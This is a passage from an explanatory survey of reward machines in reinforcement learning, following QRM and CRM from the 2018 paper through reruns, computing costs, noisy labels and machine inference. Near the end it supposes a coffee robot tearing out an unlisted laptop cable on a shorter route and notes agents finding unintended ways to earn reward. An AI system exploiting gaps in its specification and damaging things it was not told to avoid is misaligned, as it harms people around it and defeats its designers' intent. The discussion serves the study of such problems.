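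The Minecraft-like tasks range from making a plank, which takes wood and a toolshed, to getting a gem, which takes wood, a workbench, iron, a toolshed and finally an axe. QRM again beat all three baselines, and hierarchical learning again converged to a worse policy.

Water world is a two-dimensional box in which coloured balls drift at constant speed and bounce off the walls. The agent is a white ball that can speed up in any of four directions. Some tasks are as simple as touching a red ball and then a green one. A harder task has two sequences of three colours, which the agent may interleave. In two "strict" tasks, touching a wrong colour means failure. DQRM clearly outperformed the methods it was compared with, although it has no convergence guarantee.

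The 2018 paper plots the median and quartiles of these results but gives no table of scores, so readers can see which method won but not precisely by how much. The multitask design also makes it unclear why QRM beat Q-learning. The Q-learning baseline learned to deliver coffee only from its coffee episodes, while QRM also learned about coffee from the mail and patrol episodes. Some of QRM's lead may come from sharing experience across tasks rather than across the stages of one task.

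### The authors' second look

In their 2022 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues criticised their 2018 evaluation and ran new experiments. One problem was the metric. If an optimal policy finishes a task in 100 steps and a hierarchical method takes 104, the 2018 metric gives the hierarchical method a score of $\gamma^4$, which is 0.66 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.41 at $\gamma = 0.8$, although its route is only 4% longer. The 2022 paper instead uses average reward per step, which gives $100/104 \approx 0.96$ whatever the discount factor.

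On the office route discussed earlier, the options need 25 steps and the best policy needs 13, so the options score about 0.28 by the old metric and 0.52 by the new one. Both metrics give a higher score to the shorter of two routes to the same goal, so the change doesn't overturn the finding that options converge to worse routes. But the 2018 curves made the hierarchical methods look worse than they were.

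The authors also regretted reporting only multitask runs, which had led readers to think that QRM needed several tasks to be useful. In 2018 they had picked the options by hand, which their 2022 hierarchical method, HRM, made unnecessary.

The reruns used CRM, which is the same algorithm as QRM when the Q-values are stored in tables. With all four office tasks, over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned an optimal policy and far outperformed Q-learning. With only the hardest task, delivering coffee and mail, CRM still did better than Q-learning, but by less. So the number of tasks accounted for part of the gap. In both settings, HRM learned faster than CRM at first but stopped improving at a worse policy.

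The gap between CRM and Q-learning was much larger in the Minecraft-like grid than in the office, whether the agent had ten tasks or one. Rewards in the grid are so hard to reach by chance that the authors call Q-learning on its own "hopeless". Sharing experience seems to matter most where an ordinary learner would rarely see a reward.

CRM also found the best policies in water world, both with ten tasks and with only the strict red-green-blue task. The rerun gave CRM and the Double DQN baseline equally large networks, so network size doesn't explain the result. Batch size might explain some of it, because the baseline drew 32 stored experiences per update, while CRM drew 32 for every machine state. CRM therefore trained on more experiences per step, in addition to having more available.

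A separate comparison found that CRM and QRM perform about equally well in water world, provided that CRM has a larger network. QRM used many networks with the 2018 design of 6 layers of 64 units each, while CRM needed a single network with 3 layers of 1,024 units each. CRM's network has roughly a hundred times as many weights between its hidden layers as each QRM network.

### A robot that runs laps, and when sharing helps

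The 2022 paper also has the first results for reward machines on continuous control, using HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. At each step the agent decides how much force to apply to each joint. All the methods used DDPG to learn the movements, with 20 runs per task.

In one task the robot runs back and forth between points A and B for 1,000 steps. It receives a reward of 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, the robot completed about 9 laps per episode with CRM and about 6 with HRM. HRM trains the robot to reach the next point as soon as possible, so it arrives at full speed and overshoots, whereas with CRM it learns to brake before the turn. DDPG without either method was no better than random, even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing.

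CRM does well here because the robot often achieves one part of the task while attempting another. If it accidentally returns to A when it should be heading for B, it can still learn from the synthetic experiences the value of that move at the stage where A is the target.

Another task was meant to be hard for CRM. The robot must pass points B, C, D and E to reach F, and it earns 1,000 only at F. Its reward machine is a chain of six states that advances at each point. The points lie in a row, so the robot can't get to F without first passing the others. When it first arrives there, the machine is already in the last state before the reward, so CRM's synthetic experiences add nothing to the real one. HRM did best, reaching F in under 90 steps. It gets a bonus at every point, and going from each point to the next at full speed is close to the best policy overall. CRM reached F in 120 steps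 in some runs but was unreliable.

In some environments, sharing harms learning because the synthetic experiences are false. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, give the example of an agent that collects boxes from a grid, where each box disappears when the agent takes it. Once box 1 is gone, stepping on its cell triggers no event. CRM would then wrongly record that this step achieves nothing in the machine state where box 1 is still to be collected. Levina and colleagues therefore generate synthetic experiences only for machine states that the agent can still reach, a restriction similar to the one Corazza and colleagues use in their gene therapy simulation.

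### The price in computing time

CRM saves experience but spends computation. These are the average running times that Toro Icarte and colleagues reported in 2022, with the cross-product learner as the baseline:

| | Baseline, one task | CRM, one task | Baseline, all tasks | CRM, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office world | 2.5 s | 11.9 s | 2.9 s | 32.1 s |
| Minecraft-like grid | 0.9 min | 6.3 min | 1.3 min | 49.2 min |
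| Water world | 3.1 h | 3.4 h | 3.1 h | 23.4 h |

When all tasks were trained together, CRM took about 11 times as long as the baseline in the office, 38 times in the Minecraft-like grid and 8 times in water world. The multitask runs take so long because CRM also creates experiences for the tasks the agent isn't working on. HRM was slower still, at 37.1 hours for the ten water-world tasks. For a single task in water world, CRM took only about a tenth longer than the baseline, and on HalfCheetah the two took similar times. A stronger graphics processor would narrow the gap.

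Whether CRM's extra updates are worthwhile depends on how much time and wear each step involves. In the office grid, a simulated step takes almost no time, and Q-learning could take many more steps in the 32 seconds that CRM needs. CRM therefore learns from less experience there, but not necessarily in less time. On a physical robot, where each step takes real time and causes wear, the computation for a few extra updates per step would matter little.

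### How QRM and CRM compare now

Researchers still use both methods as baselines, and the basic results have held up. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, tested QRM and DQRM on two tasks in a modified office world, one of which was to visit two inner offices in order and then return to the start. QRM reached the best possible score in the grid version. DQRM did well in a version with continuous positions but fell short of optimal. Both beat ordinary Q-learning and a deep Q-network that received the last 100 environment states. Neither of those had the machine state, so the experiment shows the value of knowing the stage of the task more than the value of sharing experience. Their own method, which uses the environment state directly instead of a labelling function, only tied with QRM, as they expected, because it makes the same updates.

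Levina and colleagues provide a more demanding test, with many subtasks that the agent can complete in any order. They use "QRM" to mean plain Q-learning on the cross-product and call the 2018 idea CRM. As in the 2022 paper, CRM reached better policies than the option-based HRM and was faster than plain Q-learning, both in the office and in water world. They built on the original authors' code, so this isn't a fully independent replication.

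Their main finding is that CRM scales badly on such tasks. A reward machine needs a separate state for each subset of subtasks the agent may have completed, so $N$ subtasks require $2^N$ states. CRM's running time grows in proportion to the number of machine states, and ordinary reward machines for more than five boxes didn't fit in memory.

Levina and colleagues' alternative, QCoRM, learns one policy per subtask and a higher-level policy that chooses the order. Options work similarly, but QCoRM makes the reward for finishing a subtask depend on the length of the whole episode. This discourages the agent from rushing through one subtask at the expense of the next. When the researchers removed this feature, the agent settled on worse policies in water world. The full QCoRM learned faster than CRM in the box-collecting grid, the office and water world. On HalfCheetah, CRM learned faster at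 first when the robot had three positions to visit, but only QCoRM succeeded with four.

QRM fares worst against methods that learn a model of the environment. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* compares it with the paper's own model-based algorithm, QR-Max. The tests use larger variants of the office grid in which moves sometimes go astray. QR-Max observes the current machine state but doesn't know the machine's rules, while a second version, QR-MaxRM, gets the whole machine. The table gives the average number of steps before each method matched the optimal policy:

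| Task | QRM | QR-Max | QR-MaxRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a letter and a coffee, deliver both | 162,040 | 14,483 | 4,150 |
| Office world with a penalty of 100 for touching a decoration | 225,140 | 24,222 | 3,125 |
| Maze with a good and an ordinary coffee machine | 9,910,340 | 20,150 | 5,630 |

In the maze, delivering coffee from the ordinary coffee machine earns a reward of 1 and delivering coffee from the good one earns 1,000, but the ordinary one is nearer. QRM kept delivering the ordinary coffee for millions of steps. It explored by making a random move one time in ten, which seldom takes an agent far from a route that already earns a reward. QR-Max assumes that anything it hasn't tried enough is as good as possible, so it explores unfamiliar options. Sharing experience across the reward machine's states doesn't help QRM here, because it can only share steps the agent has taken.

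Some of the gap may come from tuning, because the learning rate, exploration rate and initial Q-values strongly affect methods like QRM. The comparison also uses methods that store values in tables, where an algorithm can count its visits to every cell, although the paper includes a version that groups continuous states into buckets. The winning method, QR-MaxRM, shares QRM's idea of using the machine to work out what each step would have meant at other stages, and it needs 3 to 8 times fewer steps than QR-Max.

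Other researchers have extended the idea to richer kinds of machine. Varricchione and colleagues compared their pushdown machines with a counting automaton whose agent learned with a counterfactual variant of QRM. That agent converged well enough for them to propose adding counterfactual experiences to their own method. *About Time* (2025) applies the same principle to tasks with deadlines and minimum delays. After each step, the agent also learns what would have happened if its clocks had shown other times or if it had waited a different length of time. In a taxi task and on a slippery frozen lake, this raised the discounted reward and shortened the episodes, even though the experiment varied only the times, not the machine state.

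## How was the paper received, and what have others had to change?

Toro Icarte and colleagues presented the paper as an oral at ICML, in one of the long talks according to Toro Icarte's web page. By 2022 the four authors could cite work that used reward machines in planning, robotics, multi-agent systems and partially observable environments. Researchers who took up the idea mostly kept the machine but dropped an assumption of the 2018 paper, such as that a person writes the machine or that the labelling function is always correct.

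### A common form for other languages

Engineers have many formal languages for describing behaviour over time, including several variants of LTL, regular expressions and logic-based programming languages for agents. None of them suits every task, and writing a separate learning algorithm for each would take a lot of work. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in *LTL and Beyond* (2019) to translate them all into reward machines, so that a single algorithm such as QRM could learn tasks written in any of these languages.

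The user writes a list of formulas, each with a reward for satisfying it. Software turns each formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the histories that satisfy it. The reward machine then runs all the automata in parallel. Its state is the list of their current states, and at each step it gives the reward for every automaton in an accepting state. The sizes multiply, so three automata with five states each can produce a machine with 125 states. For several of these logics, the size of a single automaton is also doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case, although translation tools work well in practice.

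A formula isn't always easier to write than a machine. To specify the coffee task in one version of LTL, Camacho and colleagues needed one clause to forbid decorations, another to require coffee and then the office, and a third to allow an agent that has coffee to reach the office only at the very end. Without the third clause, the agent could earn the reward a second time by being in the office again. The 2018 machine prevents this with a success state that loops on itself with reward 0.

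Another advantage of working directly in LTL is that agents can learn to follow instructions they never saw in training, as Toro Icarte and three coauthors showed in 2021. In 2022 he and his 2018 coauthors still had no equivalent for unseen reward machines.

Camacho and colleagues also used the machine to generate extra rewards automatically, a technique called reward shaping. Andrew Ng and colleagues had proved in 1999 that a bonus at each step leaves the optimal policies unchanged if it has the form $\gamma\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state})$, for any function $\Phi$. Camacho and colleagues computed $\Phi$ from the machine alone. They pretended that the agent could make any event happen at will, worked out the value $v(u)$ of each machine state on that assumption, and set $\Phi(u) = -v(u)$. In the coffee machine with $\gamma = 0.9$, having coffee is worth 1, not having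 it is worth 0.9, and both end states are worth 0. This gives the following bonuses:

| Machine state | What happens | Original reward | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | nothing | 0 | 0.09 |
| | the agent gets coffee | 0 | 0 |
| | the agent breaks a decoration | 0 | 0.9 |
| Has coffee | nothing | 0 | 0.1 |
| | the agent breaks a decoration | 0 | 1 |
| | the agent reaches the office | 1 | 1 |

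Every course of action from the start earns the same total discounted bonus, 0.9, so the original reward still decides which is best, even though breaking a decoration earns a bonus. An agent that breaks a decoration gets 0.9 for it and nothing after that. An agent that wanders around forever without coffee gets 0.09 at every step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting. An agent that gets coffee on its first step and delivers it on its second receives a bonus of 0 and then a bonus of 1, which the discount reduces to 0.9.

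Camacho and colleagues tested shaping in the three environments of the 2018 paper, with 30 runs in each. Shaping made QRM learn faster in the two grid environments but didn't help in water world, the only environment where they used neural networks. They found this counterintuitive and left the explanation to later work.

### The machine as a memory

In the 2018 paper, the agent sees the whole environment state and needs the reward machine only to keep track of its reward. An agent that sees only the room it is in must also remember what it saw in other rooms. Toro Icarte and five coauthors showed at NeurIPS 2019 that a reward machine can serve as this memory, and that a program can find the machine from the agent's experience.

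"Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning" (2019) treated finding a reward machine from experience as a discrete optimisation problem. The agent learns one policy for each machine state, and each policy looks only at the current observation. The goal is to find a machine for which the best such policies together solve the whole task optimally. In three partially observable environments, the method significantly outperformed three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms (A3C, PPO and ACER), though it still needed a correct labelling function.

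That requirement became harder to meet as the applications became more realistic. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites more than thirty projects that specify tasks in formal languages. One is a paper on vision-based robotic manipulation by Camacho and five coauthors (ICRA, 2021). A robot that relies on a camera has to work out from images whether an event has occurred.

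### Who supplies the labelling function?

Krug and Neider object that the labelling function has to be general enough to support many tasks and specific enough for the task at hand, so the designer must either keep extending it or try to foresee every task. Standard software environments don't include a labelling function, since they return only an observation and a reward. They also say that without a suitable one, a reward machine can't express even an ordinary Markovian reward, but this is true only of simple reward machines, the kind they consider.

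Each edge in their symbolic reward machines has a formula that refers directly to the numbers in the observation. For example, the condition for entering an office might be that $x$ and $y$ both lie between 5 and 6. If a person writes the machine, they describe events on the edges instead of in the labelling function. Replacing each formula with a label gives QRM again, which is why the two methods tied in their tests.

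Their other algorithm, LSRM, saves more work by learning the machine. It starts with a one-state machine and trains an agent on it. When the machine's reward differs from the one the environment gives, LSRM adds the episode to a list of counterexamples. A constraint solver then finds a machine with as few states as possible that reproduces every reward on the list, and training starts again. The user supplies the possible conditions in one version and only a template in the other, such as a box with unknown edges, and the solver fills in the template's numbers.

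Both versions reached the best possible score in the grid office. They did well but fell short of optimal in a continuous office and in a modified Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car builds up speed to climb a hill. In the modified task, the car must climb the right-hand hill, return to the valley and almost stop, then climb the left-hand hill. In the continuous office, the box LSRM learned for the first destination had edges within about 0.002 of a cell of the true ones.

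Boxes work well when an observation consists of a few coordinates, but they would be a poor way to describe a coffee machine in a camera image. The office task also gave rewards of 1, 2 and 10 at its three stages, so the solver could use the rewards to detect when a stage was complete. It would have less information in a task that gives a reward only at the end.

### What a wrong label does

Suppose the detector reports coffee where there is none. The coffee machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and no edge leads back. Even if every later label is correct, the machine still treats the coffee as collected, and the agent walks to the office with nothing to deliver. QRM can spread the error because it uses the same labels to update every machine state. In 2022 Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledged that perfect detectors are unrealistic in many real problems. They didn't know what the next machine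 state should be when a detector fails with a known probability.

Toro Icarte, by then at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, worked on an answer with Li and colleagues. The agent can work with a probability for each machine state instead of a single machine state. They illustrate the difficulties with a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot but can't reliably distinguish gold from pyrite. They compare three ways of tracking the machine state:

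- The naive method trusts the detector's best guess. The robot often digs at a nearby cell that it believes has gold with probability 0.6, then heads straight for the depot. The cell actually contains pyrite.
- Independent belief updating keeps probabilities but treats every reading as new evidence. If the robot gives a cell a 0.3 chance of gold, digging there twice raises its belief that it has gold to $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, and digging $k$ times raises it to $1 - 0.7^k$. In reality the cell either has gold or doesn't, so the belief should stay at 0.3. The trained robot dug at the same cell over and over.
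- Temporal dependency modelling uses a model that predicts the machine state from the whole history, so it can take into account that repeated readings of one cell are linked. This robot dug at several different cells.

Li and colleagues then tested the methods in three harder environments, with 8 runs each. They trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with correct labels. Temporal dependency modelling did about as well as an agent that had the true labels. A standard recurrent network, which has memory but no reward machine, made little progress.

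The other two methods sometimes failed because of how they estimated the machine state. In a driving task with a forward-facing camera, the naive agent often reversed through a red light. It couldn't see the light while reversing, and its estimate couldn't represent any doubt about whether it had broken the rule. In a cleaning task, each chore had a small chance of being done before the agent arrived. The agent with independent updates often stayed in the foyer, counting that chance again at every step until it was confident that the kitchen was clean.

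Temporal dependency modelling needs training data labelled with the true states of one particular reward machine, so a new task needs a new model. The other two methods need only an event detector, which can be a general one. In the driving task, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o images and written descriptions of the events. Without any special training, GPT-4o was nearly as effective as a detector trained for the purpose. They measured this on recorded episodes and did not train an agent with it.

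Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, do without both correct labels and a given machine. Their method, Prob-IRM, first converts each sensor reading into a probability. Suppose 2 of the 108 cells in the office have coffee, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is there. When it reports coffee, the probability that the report is true is

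$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65$$

because the many cells without coffee produce a fair number of false alarms. Prob-IRM then samples ten possible versions of each episode, and a logic-learning program looks for a simple machine that fits the likely versions. Leaving out an unlikely one costs little. If the machine's predictions of success and failure are too often wrong, the program learns a new one. This requires the agent to know for certain how each episode ended.

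In the main tests, only the sensor for a task's first event was noisy, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where the coffee and mail sensors both were. The sensors' reports were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Even when its reports are 80% reliable, the coffee sensor in the office above is wrong on only about one step in 200.

Prob-IRM did about as well as a handwritten machine on the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task at every noise level. It reliably learned to visit A, B, C and D at 100% and 90%, but did worse at 80%. It also solved three water-world tasks at all three levels. An earlier method that learns machines but assumes its sensor readings are correct did well in the office without noise, but much worse when noise was added.

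Longer tasks are a serious problem. At 80%, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, started to do worse with four and did very badly with five. The chance of a successful episode without sensor errors falls exponentially with the length of the task, so the program has too few such episodes to learn from.

Prob-IRM updates its beliefs independently, so it has the flaw that Li and colleagues described. If the agent stays at the coffee for two more steps, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although it has received no new information. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this but saw little effect in their experiments. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine outperformed the handwritten one. The handwritten machine could go straight from start to success if coffee and the office appeared together, so false alarms gradually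 raised the agent's belief that it had finished. The learned machine was less prone to this.

### Who writes the machine?

With LSRM and Prob-IRM, the designer doesn't have to write the machine, but both methods need rewards or a signal of success. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers both the machine and the labelling function from an expert's behaviour, without observing rewards or events. If the expert acts differently in the same cell after two histories, the machine must be in a different state after each. Each such pair is a constraint, and a solver looks for machines and labelling functions that satisfy all the constraints.

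They prove that histories of length $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ contain all the useful information, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For a grid of 16 cells and a machine with four states, this length is 256 steps. In practice, histories of up to 9 steps were enough to recover a patrol from A to D. The solver found 36 solutions, which differed only in the names of the states and events.

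Even this small problem produced 414 million pairs, taking up about 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore developed a version that queries the expert's behaviour only for selected pairs of histories, with priority given to those that split the remaining candidate machines most evenly. It needed 292,000 pairs and about half the computing time.

They describe the work as a foundational step. The method assumes a small, discrete environment and exact knowledge of how likely the expert is to take each action after each history. It also needs an expert who can already do the task well.

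### Counting without a limit

Bester and colleagues added counters to the machine in their 2023 paper on counting reward automata, so that it can count as far as it needs to. Their task with equal numbers of A's and C's needs only one counter. It goes up at each A and down at each C, and the machine gives the reward when the counter returns to zero. The pushdown machines of Varricchione and colleagues instead have a stack, a list in which the machine can add or remove items only at the top. The rescue robot's machine can add each move to the stack on the way in and remove the moves on the way out, which gives the route in reverse.

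The agent's problem grows because it must now take the counter or stack into account as well as the machine state. QRM updates every machine state after each step, but a learner can't update every possible configuration when the counter or stack has no upper limit, so it has to choose which ones to update.

### Does a reward machine tell an agent what people want?

Even with a perfect detector, a correctly inferred machine may not describe what its designer wants. The coffee robot avoids decorations because the designer included an event for them. If a laptop cable also lies across the corridor and has no event, the robot loses no reward by tearing it out, and it will do so if that route is a step shorter. QRM's guarantee of an optimal policy doesn't prevent this, because the policy is optimal for the machine as written.

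In 2022, Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote that a designer may forget to penalise harmful changes to the environment, and that an agent may find unintended ways to earn its reward. They cited Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who had argued that a handwritten reward function is only evidence of what its designer intended. Toro Icarte and colleagues thought that reward machines do not solve these problems in general, but may make it easier to specify tasks that unfold over time.

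In his dissertation, Toro Icarte reports results on learning from less experience and coping with partial observability. He ends by discussing how reward machines might help with other long-standing problems, including guaranteeing that an optimal policy is safe and making an agent's behaviour interpretable.

He also worked on side effects more directly. In *Be Considerate*, a 2022 paper with Parand Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, the agent's reward also depends on how much reward others in the environment can expect in the future. An agent therefore loses reward if it makes the office harder for others to use. The designer doesn't have to list every kind of damage as an event, but the agent needs some estimate of what the others are trying to achieve. The designer can also set how much weight the others receive, and in grid experiments the agents' behaviour ranged from self-centred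 to selfless.
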